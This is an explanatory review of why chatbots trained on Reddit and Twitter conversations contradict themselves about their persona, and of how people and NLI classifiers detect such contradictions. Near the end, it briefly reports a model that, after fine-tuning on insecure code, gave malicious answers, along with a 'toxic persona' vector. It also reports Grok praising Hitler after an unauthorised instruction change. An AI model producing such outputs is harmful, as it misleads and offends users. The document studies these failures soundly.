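# Persona and self-consistency failures in open-domain dialogue models trained on forum conversations

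## Forum-trained chatbots and the ways they contradict themselves

An open-domain dialogue model is a program that chats on any subject, unlike a task-oriented system, which does a job such as booking a restaurant or checking a calendar. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim of open-domain dialogue as a long conversation that the user finds engaging. From about 2015 to 2022, researchers built such models by training neural networks on very large collections of human conversation, especially comment threads from the forum site Reddit. The models wrote fluently but contradicted themselves about who they were, what they owned and how they lived.

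*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) presents DECODE, a dataset of contradictory dialogues. In a typical case, a person asked a bot about its work, and the bot replied that it was a stay-at-home mom. When the person asked how many kids it had, the bot said it had none yet but planned on getting married soon.

### Predicting the next utterance

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, describe the training method with a simple example. If one person says "ABC" and another replies "WXYZ", they train the network to map "ABC" to "WXYZ". Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, call this next utterance prediction, where an utterance is one speaker's turn. The network processes an utterance as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability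 of coming next.

Write the conversation so far as tokens $x_1$ to $x_m$ and the reply as tokens $x_{m+1}$ to $x_N$. The probability of the reply $T$ given the conversation $S$ is then a product, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) give in *DialoGPT* as

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short reply the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the whole reply has probability 1/64. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability for replies that people wrote, in practice by minimising its negative logarithm, which is equivalent. The formula has no term for agreement with what the speaker said before, so earlier turns matter only as far as they help predict the next token. Vinyals and Le recognised the problem immediately, writing that their objective does not capture what people try to achieve by talking and that their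 model had no component to ensure consistency.

### From a thread to training pairs

A forum thread is structured as a tree. The opening post is the root, and each comment is attached to the post or comment it answers. If a user posts a question, two people answer it, and a fourth person replies to the first answer, the tree has two branches, and the path down each one reads like a conversation.

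Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, treat each turn on a path as a response and up to seven turns before it as the context. The thread above yields three training pairs: the question with the first answer, the question with the second answer, and the question and first answer together, paired with the last reply. Zhang and colleagues instead keep each path from root to tip as one training text, and the model learns to predict every turn in it from the turns above. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, train their model to produce a comment given the full preceding thread.

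All three teams filter the text first. Roller and colleagues drop any comment that contains a web link, has fewer than five characters, comes from a known bot or sits more than seven levels deep in a thread. They also drop every comment beneath it. The other teams' filters add rules against offensive language and heavy repetition. None of the filters has a rule about what writers claim about themselves.

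This first stage, pretraining, supplies most of a model's fluency. But a Reddit thread is a group discussion, and a chatbot talks with one person. Roller and colleagues therefore added a second stage, fine-tuning, which continues the training on smaller and cleaner sets of two-person chats by paid crowdworkers. They used four:

- ConvAI2 (140,000 utterances), a version of the PersonaChat dataset, in which each worker plays a character from a few written sentences
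- Empathetic Dialogues (50,000), in which one worker describes a personal situation and the other listens
- Wizard of Wikipedia (194,000), in which the workers discuss a topic in depth
- Blended Skill Talk (76,000), which mixes the other three

The fine-tuning data contained about 460,000 utterances, compared with 1.5 billion Reddit comments in the pretraining data, but it had a large effect on how much people liked the model. Judges compared conversations and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to. They chose the 2.7-billion-parameter model over Meena 53% of the time after pretraining alone and 75% of the time after fine-tuning.

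### The main systems and their place in time

Vinyals and Le trained their open-domain model, a precursor to the forum-trained models, on film subtitles. Microsoft released DialoGPT, the first of the large Reddit models discussed here, in November 2019.

| System | Maker and year | Largest model | Conversation data for the main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | Microsoft, 2019 | 762 million parameters | 147 million Reddit exchanges, 2005–2017 |
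| Meena | Google, 2020 | 2.6 billion parameters | 867 million pairs from public social media conversations |
| BlenderBot | Facebook, 2020 | 9.4 billion parameters | 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then crowdsourced chats |

These systems are no longer current. Training methods were already changing in 2022, when Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described Google's next chatbot in *LaMDA*. They pretrained it on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and ordinary web documents, and noted that earlier dialogue models had learned from dialogue alone. Developers now start from a general language model, which learns from text of every kind, and then train it to behave as an assistant.

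Language models are still trained on forum text, though. Reddit supplies 11.9% of the pretraining tokens for a set of small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026). *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes Reddit comments from 2005 to 2022 in its stand-in for the text that current models learn from. Reddit posts and comments also form one of the training sets in *FlexOlmo* (2025), a project on open language models, although a change in Reddit's policy in 2023 ended unrestricted downloads of that data. Reddit now charges for access, and its shares had their worst fall ever in the summer of 2026 after it announced no new data licensing agreements, according to The Straits Times (*Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026). It is hard to know from outside how much forum text goes into the leading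 commercial models, although their makers usually share basic facts such as the size of the training corpus or its main sources, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

### Scoring a model and choosing its reply

Experiments on these systems repeatedly report two scores, perplexity and hits@1. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. The three-token reply above, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Perplexities are not comparable between models with different vocabularies. Hits@1 is the share of cases in which a model ranks the true reply first among a fixed number of candidate replies, often 20 or 100.

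A trained model outputs only probabilities, so a separate procedure is needed to turn them into a sentence. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial replies, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. Sampling draws each token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often.

The choice between beam search and sampling affects the character that a user meets. Adiwardana and colleagues asked the same network "Why do you like the ocean?" under both procedures. Of the ten best replies from beam search, seven were variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." and the other three asked "Why don't you like the ocean?" Sampling gave much livelier answers. In one, the speaker had moved to Hawaii a year earlier and was going to college for marine biology. Another speaker was from the Pacific Northwest and found the beach too hot, another was born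 in the desert, and another lived in California and went to the ocean almost every weekend. Any of these is a good reply. Meena sent the user only the most probable of its samples, but the rest of the conversation still had to fit whichever life story that reply contained. Beam search does not prevent contradictions either. Roller and colleagues used it for BlenderBot and still report that their models "occasionally contradict themselves", the larger ones less often.

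### Four kinds of failure

A model contradicts itself when it says something that could not plausibly come from the same speaker as one of its earlier utterances. For example, one bot claimed to be a stay-at-home mother and also to have no children. Nie and colleagues do not say which of several models from the BlenderBot study this was. They also told some of their crowdworkers to goad the bots into contradictions, so the exchange does not show how often contradictions occurred.

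When Vinyals and Le asked their subtitle-trained model "what is your job?", it answered "i'm a lawyer"; when they asked "what do you do?", it answered "i'm a doctor". A few people hold both qualifications, but Welleck and colleagues still count the pair as a contradiction because the same character is unlikely to say both. This broader test seems right for conversation, since a listener who hears both answers in a row concludes that nobody in particular is speaking, rather than imagining someone with both qualifications. However, the test requires someone to judge what is likely, and judges can differ. It also misses some lapses. Roller and colleagues describe a bot that hears about the user's dog and later asks what pets the user has, which looks like forgetting but doesn't contradict anything the bot has claimed.

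A persona contradiction is a reply that conflicts with the persona sentences, the short first-person facts that a developer includes in the model's input. For example, a model given "i am 7 foot tall" would contradict its persona if it replied "height is missing from my stature". Welleck and colleagues label this pair of sentences contradictory. A model can make this error in its first reply, before it has said anything else about its height.

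In a case of mistaken identity, the model speaks as its conversation partner or claims the partner's role or experiences as its own. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, studied this in a fantasy role-playing game. In one example, their model played a guest in a barn and its partner played a thief. When the thief said that he meant no harm, the model replied, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!" Shuster and colleagues regard such errors as an important class of contradictions. This reply conflicts with the model's assigned role but not with anything it had said earlier, since it had only called out to ask who was there. A check that compares the model's utterances only with one another could therefore miss the error.

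A machine-impossible claim is a statement that a machine could not truthfully make about itself. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) gives the example "that movie made me cry". The sentence would be unremarkable from a human speaker, and it may be consistent with everything else in the conversation.

One reply can fail in several ways at once. The bot that called itself a stay-at-home mom made a claim that can't be true of a machine before it contradicted itself. If it had instead named two children and remembered them for the rest of the chat, it would have been consistent but would have added more false details to that claim.

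### Consistency is not truth

In another conversation, the subtitle model that gave its job as both lawyer and doctor produced biographical answers that were consistent with each other but all false. It gave its name as Julia and its date of birth as 20 July 1977, and answered that it was a woman who lived "out in the boonies".

Thoppilan and colleagues deliberately gave LaMDA a fictional role, having it teach facts about Mount Everest while pretending to be the mountain. They set up the role with a single line of greeting. Crowdworkers judged 91% of its messages consistent with the role, and some of the others referred to the mountain in the third person. Users knew that a talking mountain was fictional, but they had no such warning about the roughly 30% of responses that stated facts not traceable to any known source. Thoppilan and colleagues therefore scored role consistency and factual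 support separately. They also distinguished role consistency from consistency with what the model had said earlier in the conversation, which they counted as part of whether a reply made sense.

Ji and colleagues draw a similar distinction in the research literature. Researchers have long used "inconsistency" to describe a system contradicting its own utterances, and some have begun to use "hallucination" when a system conflicts with an outside source of facts.

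Keeping to a persona can also conflict with avoiding machine-impossible claims. Suppose a model's persona sentences include "I have two dogs" and a user asks about pets. If the model replies that it is a computer program and owns no animals, the reply is true but contradicts the persona. If it replies that both dogs are asleep on the sofa, the reply fits the persona but is a machine-impossible claim.

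## Why learning from many authors produces incompatible answers

A large collection of forum comments will contain both "I have two dogs" and "I have never owned a pet", and each is probably true of the person who wrote it. Next-utterance training normally gives a model the text of the conversation but not who wrote the reply. The model therefore learns what anybody might say at that point, so the same chatbot produces both sentences.

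### A reply averaged over its possible authors

Call the unseen author of a reply $z$, and the conversation so far the context. By the law of total probability, the chance of a given reply in the data is

$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}, z)$$

The last factor is the chance that author $z$ would write this reply, and the factor before it weights that by the chance that $z$ is writing, given the conversation so far. Training by maximum likelihood (raising the probability of the replies that people wrote) pushes a model towards this weighted average, because its expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions in the data. This holds even if the model stores nothing like a list of authors.

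A model that averages over many authors can still answer consistently. Suppose the context includes "I live in Los Angeles", and the model has learned that whoever wrote that sentence is also writing the next reply. It then gives almost no weight to authors who live elsewhere, so its later answers about home should agree with the first. Contradictions arise when the model's earlier answers have too little influence on how it weights the authors, so that each new question draws again on the whole population.

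The user's message also influences which answer the model gives. Roller and colleagues noticed that when a user mentioned having a dog, BlenderBot tended to say that it had one too and loved walking it, probably because people who reply to comments about dogs are often dog owners. This answer may contradict what the bot said about pets earlier.

### The 2016 transcript

*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) includes a clear example of incompatible answers from a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. The model answered Los Angeles when asked where it lived now, Madrid when asked in which city, and England when asked in which country. It gave Canada as its birthplace, England as where it was from, and Texas as where it grew up. It gave its age as 16 and then as 18. It gave its major as psychology, but answered English literature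 when asked what it had studied in college.

The answers Los Angeles, Madrid and England are incompatible because a person can't live in all three at once. The answers Canada and Texas are compatible, since a person can be born in Canada and grow up in Texas.

The dataset that Li and colleagues describe comes from Twitter, which is a microblog rather than a forum. It has replies from 74,003 users, cut into three-turn sequences of context, message and reply. A model trained on these sequences is given at most one turn before the question it is answering, so each answer is close to a fresh draw from the population of users. BlenderBot and the other large Reddit models are given more of the conversation, so the transcript probably makes the problem look worse than it was for them.

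Li and colleagues describe the most likely reply as "in effect a consensus response of the humans represented in the training data". But this consensus is separate for each question, so the answers together need not match those of any one person. When Li and colleagues gave the network a learned vector for each user, perplexity fell from 47.2 to 42.2, so information about the writer helped predict the reply.

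### An illustration with home towns

Suppose half the authors who might answer "Where are you from?" come from London, 30% from Chicago and 20% from Toronto, and the model draws its answer at random in those proportions. Two independent answers agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they disagree 62% of the time.

Now suppose that with probability $q$ the model treats its earlier answer as its own and repeats it, and that otherwise it draws afresh. Then

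$$P(\text{disagreement}) = (1 - q) \times 0.62$$

If $q$ is 0.5, the two answers disagree 31% of the time, and if $q$ is 0.9, about 6% of the time. Even at the lower rate, if ten facts of this kind each come up twice in a long chat and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 47%.

Always choosing the most likely reply doesn't prevent contradictions, because rewording a question can change which reply is most likely. With the proportions above, the model would answer London every time it received the same question in the same context. But "What's your hometown?" might appear more often in conversations between Americans, so that the authors who answer it split 35% London, 45% Chicago and 20% Toronto. The most likely answer is then Chicago. If the first answer has no influence on the second, the model will contradict itself every time someone asks both questions,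 even with no randomness in how it chooses replies.

How answers are phrased can have a similar effect, because the search for the most likely reply compares sentences rather than meanings. Suppose half the authors live in the United States but divide their answers among "the US", "America" and "the States", while 30% live in England and all write "England". If no single name for the United States reaches 30%, the model answers "England". This might partly explain why the Twitter model gave its home as Los Angeles under one wording of the question and England under another.

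### Threads in which the speaker keeps changing

A model can learn to rely on its own earlier answers only from examples in which the author of the reply also wrote one of the earlier turns. In a two-person chat, every second turn has the same author, but in a forum thread, the context of a comment is the chain of comments above it, which may all be by other people. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) describes training data built this way from 3.7 billion Reddit comments in 256 million threads.

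Suppose Anna writes in a forum thread that she is from London, Ben replies to her, and Carla replies to Ben that she is from Chicago. The two statements don't conflict, because they come from different people. But if the training text omits the names, the thread looks like a two-person chat in which the first speaker changes her home town. A model trained on many such examples would learn that a home town mentioned two turns earlier is weak evidence of where the next speaker comes from.

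In a simplified case, the training data determines $q$. Suppose an earlier turn and the reply have the same author in a fraction $a$ of the training examples, and nothing in the text reveals when they do. The best prediction then treats the earlier turn as the speaker's own with probability $a$, so $q = a$. In practice, the wording and order of the turns give some clues, so $q$ could be higher. Fine-tuning on two-person chats should raise it further.

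The available figures on how often authors return approximate $a$ but don't measure it, so a low $q$ is an inference from them. *From Niche to Mainstream* (Nudo, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) compared discussions on six platforms. On Reddit, the median probability that a person who commented under a post left only one comment there was 0.78. It was 0.68 on Usenet (an older network of discussion groups), 0.87 on Twitter and 0.94 on Facebook. These figures cover whole threads, but someone who returns may comment on a different branch, where their first comment isn't part of the context. On the other hand, people who return write more comments each, so they make up a larger share of the training examples than of the commenters.

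Threads also tend to be shallow. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed five days of posts from six technical Reddit communities and found that 36.2% of comments received a direct reply. On average, the deepest comment in a thread was 2.17 levels below the opening post. If Anna comments on someone else's post, Ben replies and Anna answers him, her second comment is at level three, so even this short exchange goes deeper than the average thread. However, the five-day window will have cut some threads short, and other communities may have longer exchanges.

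Reddit does contain long exchanges between two people. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) draws on 2.3 million reply chains from 2019 to 2022, each between exactly two users. They contain 16.9 million comments in total, or about seven per chain. A model could learn to stay consistent from these chains, but they are a small part of the billions of comments posted on the site in a few years.

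Dialogue training usually leaves out commenters' names, which are informative. *Characterizing and curating conversation threads* (2013) describes an attempt to predict whether a Facebook commenter would return to a thread. The most useful predictors were the identities of the people who had commented, especially the most recent few.

In *PLATO-XL*, Bao, He and colleagues at Baidu (2021) blame the structure of threads. They write that models trained on social media conversations "tend to mix information from multiple characters in the context". Their remedy was to label turns by who wrote them. In PLATO-XL, a dialogue model with 11 billion parameters, earlier turns by the reply's author carry the same label as the reply, and other people's turns carry different labels. An earlier Baidu model also used labels, but it assigned them as if two speakers were taking turns, which often isn't true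 on social media.

Judges marked 2.4% of PLATO-XL's English replies as inconsistent, compared with 8.4% for the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. This result fits Bao and colleagues' explanation. But PLATO-XL was also about four times as large as BlenderBot, and they did not train a version of it without the labels, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

### How the training loss treats a contradiction

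Maximum likelihood scores a model only on the probability it gives to the reply someone wrote. Suppose a speaker has said she has no children, and her next reply in the data is "No, but I'd like some." Two models each give that reply a probability of 0.2. The first spreads the remaining 0.8 over other sensible replies, while the second puts most of it on "Yes, two boys." Both models have the same loss on this reply, −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

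Training indirectly discourages contradictions. Probabilities must add up to one, so making the reply a person wrote more likely makes the others less likely, and people seldom contradict themselves within a conversation. Roller and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary language, but they expected unusual user messages to bring contradictions back.

This indirect pressure was weak in an experiment by Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), reported in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They pretrained a model on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples and fine-tuned it on ConvAI2, a set of chats in which people play assigned characters. They then gave it one sentence and measured the probability it assigned to various second sentences. On average, the model rated contradictory sentences (perplexity 12.5) as more probable than neutral ones (perplexity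 36.7), which neither followed from the first sentence nor conflicted with it. In direct comparisons, it preferred the neutral sentence only 18% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a full conversation as context, the figure rose to 37%.

Part of this gap may have little to do with consistency, because a neutral sentence can change the subject, which makes it harder to predict, while a contradictory one usually repeats words from the first sentence. Li, Roller and colleagues suspected that both this overlap and the model's inability to recognise incoherence were causes. In one of their examples, which keeps the subject fixed, a speaker said that they did not like running. The model then gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so it rated the contradiction as more likely.

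A model can contradict itself even when it draws heavily on what it said before, by repeating the topic and most of the words but reversing the meaning. Labelling each post with its author would not fix this. Unlikelihood training targets the problem directly by lowering the probability of replies marked as contradictory. Nie and colleagues also show BlenderBot contradicting itself on a matter unrelated to its persona, and differences between authors' lives don't explain that kind of error well.

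### What larger models change

Roller and colleagues observed that the larger BlenderBot models contradicted themselves less often, but they did not measure this. Nie and colleagues looked at the same family of models and concluded that scaling "has not made the problem go away", even at 9.4 billion parameters. Both statements can be true because contradictions can become rarer without disappearing. A user who notices one in a long chat may not care that a smaller model would have produced more.

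A larger model should be somewhat more consistent, because it predicts text better, which includes making better use of clues about who is speaking. But BlenderBot's perplexity on unseen Reddit comments fell only from 13.3 to 12.2 between 2.7 and 9.4 billion parameters. If few words in a forum comment depend on what the same author said earlier, even a large model will learn little about staying consistent from the data.

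Bao and colleagues measured inconsistency in models of many sizes. Each model played both speakers in its conversations, and crowdworkers judged 50 conversations per model. They marked a reply as inconsistent if it conflicted with itself or with the conversation so far.

| Language | Model | Parameters | Inconsistent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DialoGPT | 345 million | 50.8% |
| English | PLATO-2 | 1.6 billion | 6.8% |
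| English | BlenderBot | 2.7 billion | 8.4% |
| English | PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 2.4% |
| Chinese | CDial-GPT | 95 million | 10.4% |
| Chinese | PLATO-2 | 336 million | 1.6% |
| Chinese | ProphetNet-X | 379 million | 4.8% |
| Chinese | EVA | 2.8 billion | 3.2% |
| Chinese | PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 0.4% |

The largest model did best in both languages, but the order below it doesn't follow size. The Chinese PLATO-2 had half EVA's rate of inconsistency with about an eighth of its parameters. With so few conversations, a difference of one or two percentage points is only a handful of replies and may be chance. The gap between DialoGPT and the other English models is far too large to be chance, but size explains it poorly. Unlike DialoGPT, BlenderBot and PLATO-2 had been fine-tuned on clean two-person chats. The table is consistent with some benefit from scale, but suggests that training data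 and methods matter at least as much.

### From many speakers to one assistant

Current language models still begin with many possible speakers. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an early 2026 article from Understanding AI, explains that after pretraining a model has no default personality and continues a text in the manner of whoever seems to have written it. Its author gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, 143 words from a colleague's recent piece. The model identified the colleague, even though the piece was newer than the model. In the formula, the short passage had moved much of the weight onto one person.

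This was a single informal trial, and the model's attempt to continue the piece in the colleague's style was poor. Still, it suggests that a large recent model can infer a lot about a speaker from a little text. This should make it easier for the model to continue as the same speaker, which means a higher $q$.

Developers then train the model to play one character by default. In early 2022, OpenAI first trained a model on chat sessions written by people, then had 40 contractors rank replies and used reinforcement learning to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. From January 2023, hidden instructions at the start of each chat also identified the model as ChatGPT. Anthropic later added what it calls character training, which teaches its model Claude to associate itself with a detailed set of values and interests. After such training, the model assigns most of the probability to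 one speaker before the user types anything, so its answers to questions about age or home should no longer draw on the lives of thousands of different people.

The model can still imitate the other speakers, however. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows program studied three open-weight models and found an internal pattern in each that tracked how strongly the model was behaving as an assistant, which they called the Assistant Axis. The models were more likely to role-play as something else when its value was low, and they returned to ordinary assistant behaviour when the researchers raised it.

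Fine-tuning can also bring out a different character by accident. In early 2025, a group supervised by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans trained a model to write insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and in one case named Hitler, Goebbels and Himmler as its ideal dinner guests. This did not happen when the training prompts gave teaching as the reason for the insecure code. OpenAI reproduced the effect in its model o3-mini and found internal patterns that were common in the affected models and rare in normal ones, including one it called a "toxic persona" vector. Evans said at the time that his group had no full explanation, but the findings fit the idea that the new training made the model more likely to act as a character it had already learned from its data.

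A recent commercial chatbot has also contradicted itself. According to a commentator quoted by Understanding AI, the Grok bot on X (formerly Twitter) praised Hitler on 8 July 2025 when users baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change that added instructions to the bot's input, including one to "keep it engaging". The bot could also read users' reactions as they came in. The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in the same way, which suggests that the X bot's input, and not the underlying model alone, caused the behaviour.

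## How people and classifiers detect contradictions

Most contradictions are less obvious than Grok's conflicting statements about Hitler. To find out how often chatbots contradict themselves, researchers have asked people to mark contradictions in conversation logs, and have trained classifiers to do the same more cheaply. The results depend a good deal on the length of the conversations and on what the judges counted as a contradiction.

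### Why short chats hid BlenderBot's faults

Roller and colleagues had judges compare BlenderBot's conversations with conversations between two people. The judges chose the 2.7-billion-parameter model as the more engaging speaker 49% of the time. The researchers did not accept that their model talked nearly as well as a person, so they searched the logs for failures. They found that the bot forgot things, claimed to have the same pets as users, and contradicted itself, in one case by mixing up Georgia and the Midwest.

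They blamed the test for missing this. A crowdworker opened each conversation with "Hi!" and no set topic, and could stop after 14 turns, seven from each side. The speakers usually spent that time getting to know each other, and the bot often changed the subject. A bot that never returns to a subject has little chance to contradict itself on it. Judging the chats one at a time also hid other habits. The bot said "do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, while humans said it 6 times in the same number of utterances. Its habit of claiming the same pets as the user was also hard to notice, because it seems friendly in any one chat.

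BlenderBot was likely to contradict itself more often in longer chats, because its input held at most 128 tokens of conversation. Its replies averaged 21 tokens and its partners' messages 16, so the input covered only about the last seven turns. Even in a 14-turn chat, the bot's first answers about itself had dropped out of the input by the end.

Roller and colleagues collected 100 conversations of 28 turns, twice the original length, and compared the second halves with the original short chats. They found no statistically significant difference. Little can be concluded from this, because a judge who reads only the second half of a conversation can't tell that it conflicts with the first. The researchers recognised that judges might need the whole conversation, but expected reading it to be hard work for someone who had not taken part.

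### Counting errors by hand

In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) studied Chirpy Cardinal, an experimental chatbot that US customers talked to through Amazon's voice assistant as part of the Alexa Prize competition. They examined the part of the bot that generated replies with GPT-2, a general language model fine-tuned on conversations about personal experiences, so it was not a forum-trained model in the sense used here. An expert labelled 100 randomly chosen replies, each with the conversation that led up to it, and found at least one error in 53 of them.

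See and Manning had no label for self-contradiction. Their closest label was hallucination, which included cases where the bot confused itself with the user. They found hallucination in 17% of replies, but speech recognition and background noise caused some of it. In the 69 cases where the user's message was clear and the user was not already dissatisfied, the rate was 10%. In these cases, the rate of questions that the user had already answered was 16%, up from 12% overall. Discussions with this part of the bot averaged fewer than three replies, so it had little opportunity to contradict itself.

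Users expressed dissatisfaction in the next message after only 8 of the 53 errors. Some instead explained things, such as what it means to clean a room. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore miss most errors.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, counted self-contradictions directly. They recruited 46 undergraduates to hold 400 conversations, averaging 30 turns each, with four chatbots, including two versions of BlenderBot. Trained annotators then marked whether each bot reply showed each of 16 behaviours, a method called ABC-Eval.

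| Study | What the annotators counted | Share of bot replies |
|---|---|---|
| See and Manning | Refers to something never mentioned, credits the user with words they did not say, confuses itself with the user, or answers itself | 17% |
| See and Manning | Asks for information the user has already given | 12% |
| ABC-Eval | Contradicts something the bot said earlier | About 5% |
| ABC-Eval | Contradicts or misremembers something the user said earlier | About 5% |

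Each of these conversations contained about 15 bot replies, so at a rate of 5%, 54% of conversations would contain at least one self-contradiction if the errors were independent. Consistency errors seem to have mattered to the students, since they were among the better predictors of how highly the students rated a conversation.

Counting self-contradictions reply by reply was also more sensitive than asking for an overall impression. Finch and colleagues had other annotators rate the consistency of whole conversations from 1 to 5. With samples of equal size, the ratings differed significantly for two of the six pairs of bots, and the self-contradiction counts differed significantly for five.

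People often disagree about which replies contain self-contradictions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) compared two people's labels for the same 1,634 replies from ABC-Eval. The comparison used F1, which combines precision (the share of marked replies that are errors) with recall (the share of errors that are marked). With one person's labels taken as correct, the other's had an F1 of 44.3% for self-contradictions. The published figures imply that each person marked about 101 replies, and that only about 45 of these were marked by both.

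The same two people agreed on 93.1% of all replies, which looks much better but means little. If two people each marked 6% of replies at random, they would still agree about 88% of the time, simply because most replies are unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is about 0.4 for these self-contradiction labels, so any classifier tested against one person's labels will appear to make mistakes that another person would also have made.

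### Contradiction as a relation between two sentences

Most contradiction detectors derive from natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Welleck and colleagues applied NLI to dialogue by assuming that every contradiction is between two sentences, either two utterances by the same speaker or an utterance and a persona sentence.

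A classifier of this kind needs labelled training pairs, and the existing ones did not transfer well to dialogue. A classifier trained on SNLI, a large collection derived from image captions, labelled 46% of dialogue pairs correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 35%.

Welleck and colleagues therefore built a new dataset, Dialogue NLI, from the PersonaChat conversations. Crowdworkers first reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). A program then attached each triple to utterances by speakers who had been given that persona sentence, if the utterance contained the triple's object or closely matched the persona sentence's wording. "No, but my dog sometimes does" received the same triple as "I have a pet dog".

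Once the sentences had triples, the labels followed by rule. Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment. Neutral pairs included small talk matched with a persona sentence, and facts that have nothing to do with each other, such as owning a car and owning pets. Contradictions came from changing one part of a triple and finding or writing a sentence to match:

- Swapping the relation turns liking an activity into disliking it. "I really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" then contradicts "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden".
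- Swapping the entity turns a short person into a tall one. This works only for relations where one value rules out another, since a person can own both a dog and a cat.
- Swapping the number turns three sisters into four.

The training set has 310,110 pairs, of which 110,110 are contradictions. Entity swaps supply 71% of the contradictions, so a classifier trained on the set gets far more examples of conflicts over attributes than over, say, numbers. The labels are also imperfect. Welleck and colleagues showed each test pair to three people, and only three quarters of the pairs qualified for a stricter "gold" set, which required at least two of the three to agree with the automatic label.

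The best classifier, ESIM, which compares the words of one sentence with those of the other, reached 88.2% accuracy on the full test set and 92.5% on the gold set. Given the correct triples instead of the sentences, it scored 99.7% on the gold set. Most of the difficulty is therefore in working out which fact each sentence states, rather than in comparing the facts.

Some of the accuracy may also come from shortcuts. Recognising a contradiction requires both sentences, but a classifier given only one sentence of each pair still labelled 51.5% of the gold set correctly, compared with 35% from always guessing the most common label.

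### DECODE: contradictions written to order

Dialogue NLI covers personal facts from one collection of chats. Nie and colleagues wanted a detector for contradictions of any kind, so they had crowdworkers write examples. Each crowdworker received the opening of a conversation from one of the four datasets used to fine-tune BlenderBot and added one or two utterances, the last of which had to contradict something the same speaker had said. The crowdworkers also marked the earlier utterances it contradicted.

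Each worker had to pass a short test and could write at most 20 examples. Together they wrote 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three more people checked some of these, and Nie and colleagues reserved for development and testing the 4,121 on which all three agreed. They then added an equal number of ordinary dialogues from the same sources.

The second test set came from conversations between workers and the models from the BlenderBot study. The workers marked replies that contradicted earlier ones. The set contains 764 dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction by the bot, and three other people verified every label. No detector was trained on these dialogues, so they show how well a detector works on errors that nobody wrote on purpose.

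Nie and colleagues compared two ways of applying a classifier $f$ to a conversation. The first joins all the earlier utterances $u_0$ to $u_{n-1}$ into one text, with markers for who is speaking, and compares that text with the newest utterance $u_n$:

$$\hat{y} = f([u_0, u_1, \ldots, u_{n-1}],\, u_n)$$

The second takes the set $S$ of earlier utterances by the same speaker, compares each one with the newest, and keeps the highest score:

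$$\hat{y} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

Both versions report a contradiction if the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose a bot has said it works nights, loves jazz and has never been abroad, and it now mentions its year in Rome. If pairing the new remark with each earlier one gives scores of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.93, the result is 0.93. The pairwise method also identifies the remark about never having been abroad as the evidence.

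The table gives the accuracy of both methods with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as the classifier. Random guessing would score 50%. ANLI-R3 is a set of deliberately difficult NLI examples, some related to dialogue. The last row adds SNLI and MNLI, two general NLI datasets, to the other three.

| Training data | Whole dialogue, human-written test | Whole dialogue, human-bot test | Pairs, human-written test | Pairs, human-bot test |
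|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI | 57.2% | 60.3% | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| ANLI-R3 | 82.2% | 59.7% | 81.6% | 70.5% |
| DECODE | 96.9% | 70.0% | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| All five datasets | 97.5% | 77.1% | 94.2% | 83.6% |

When trained on DECODE, the whole-dialogue method did better on contradictions written by people but much worse on those made by bots. Nie and colleagues ran a further test that helps explain why. They took contradictory dialogues and deleted the turns that the last utterance contradicted. In one dialogue, a speaker calls Brussels sprouts and liver disgusting and later says they sound delicious. Deleting the first remark removes the contradiction, so the correct label changes to non-contradictory.

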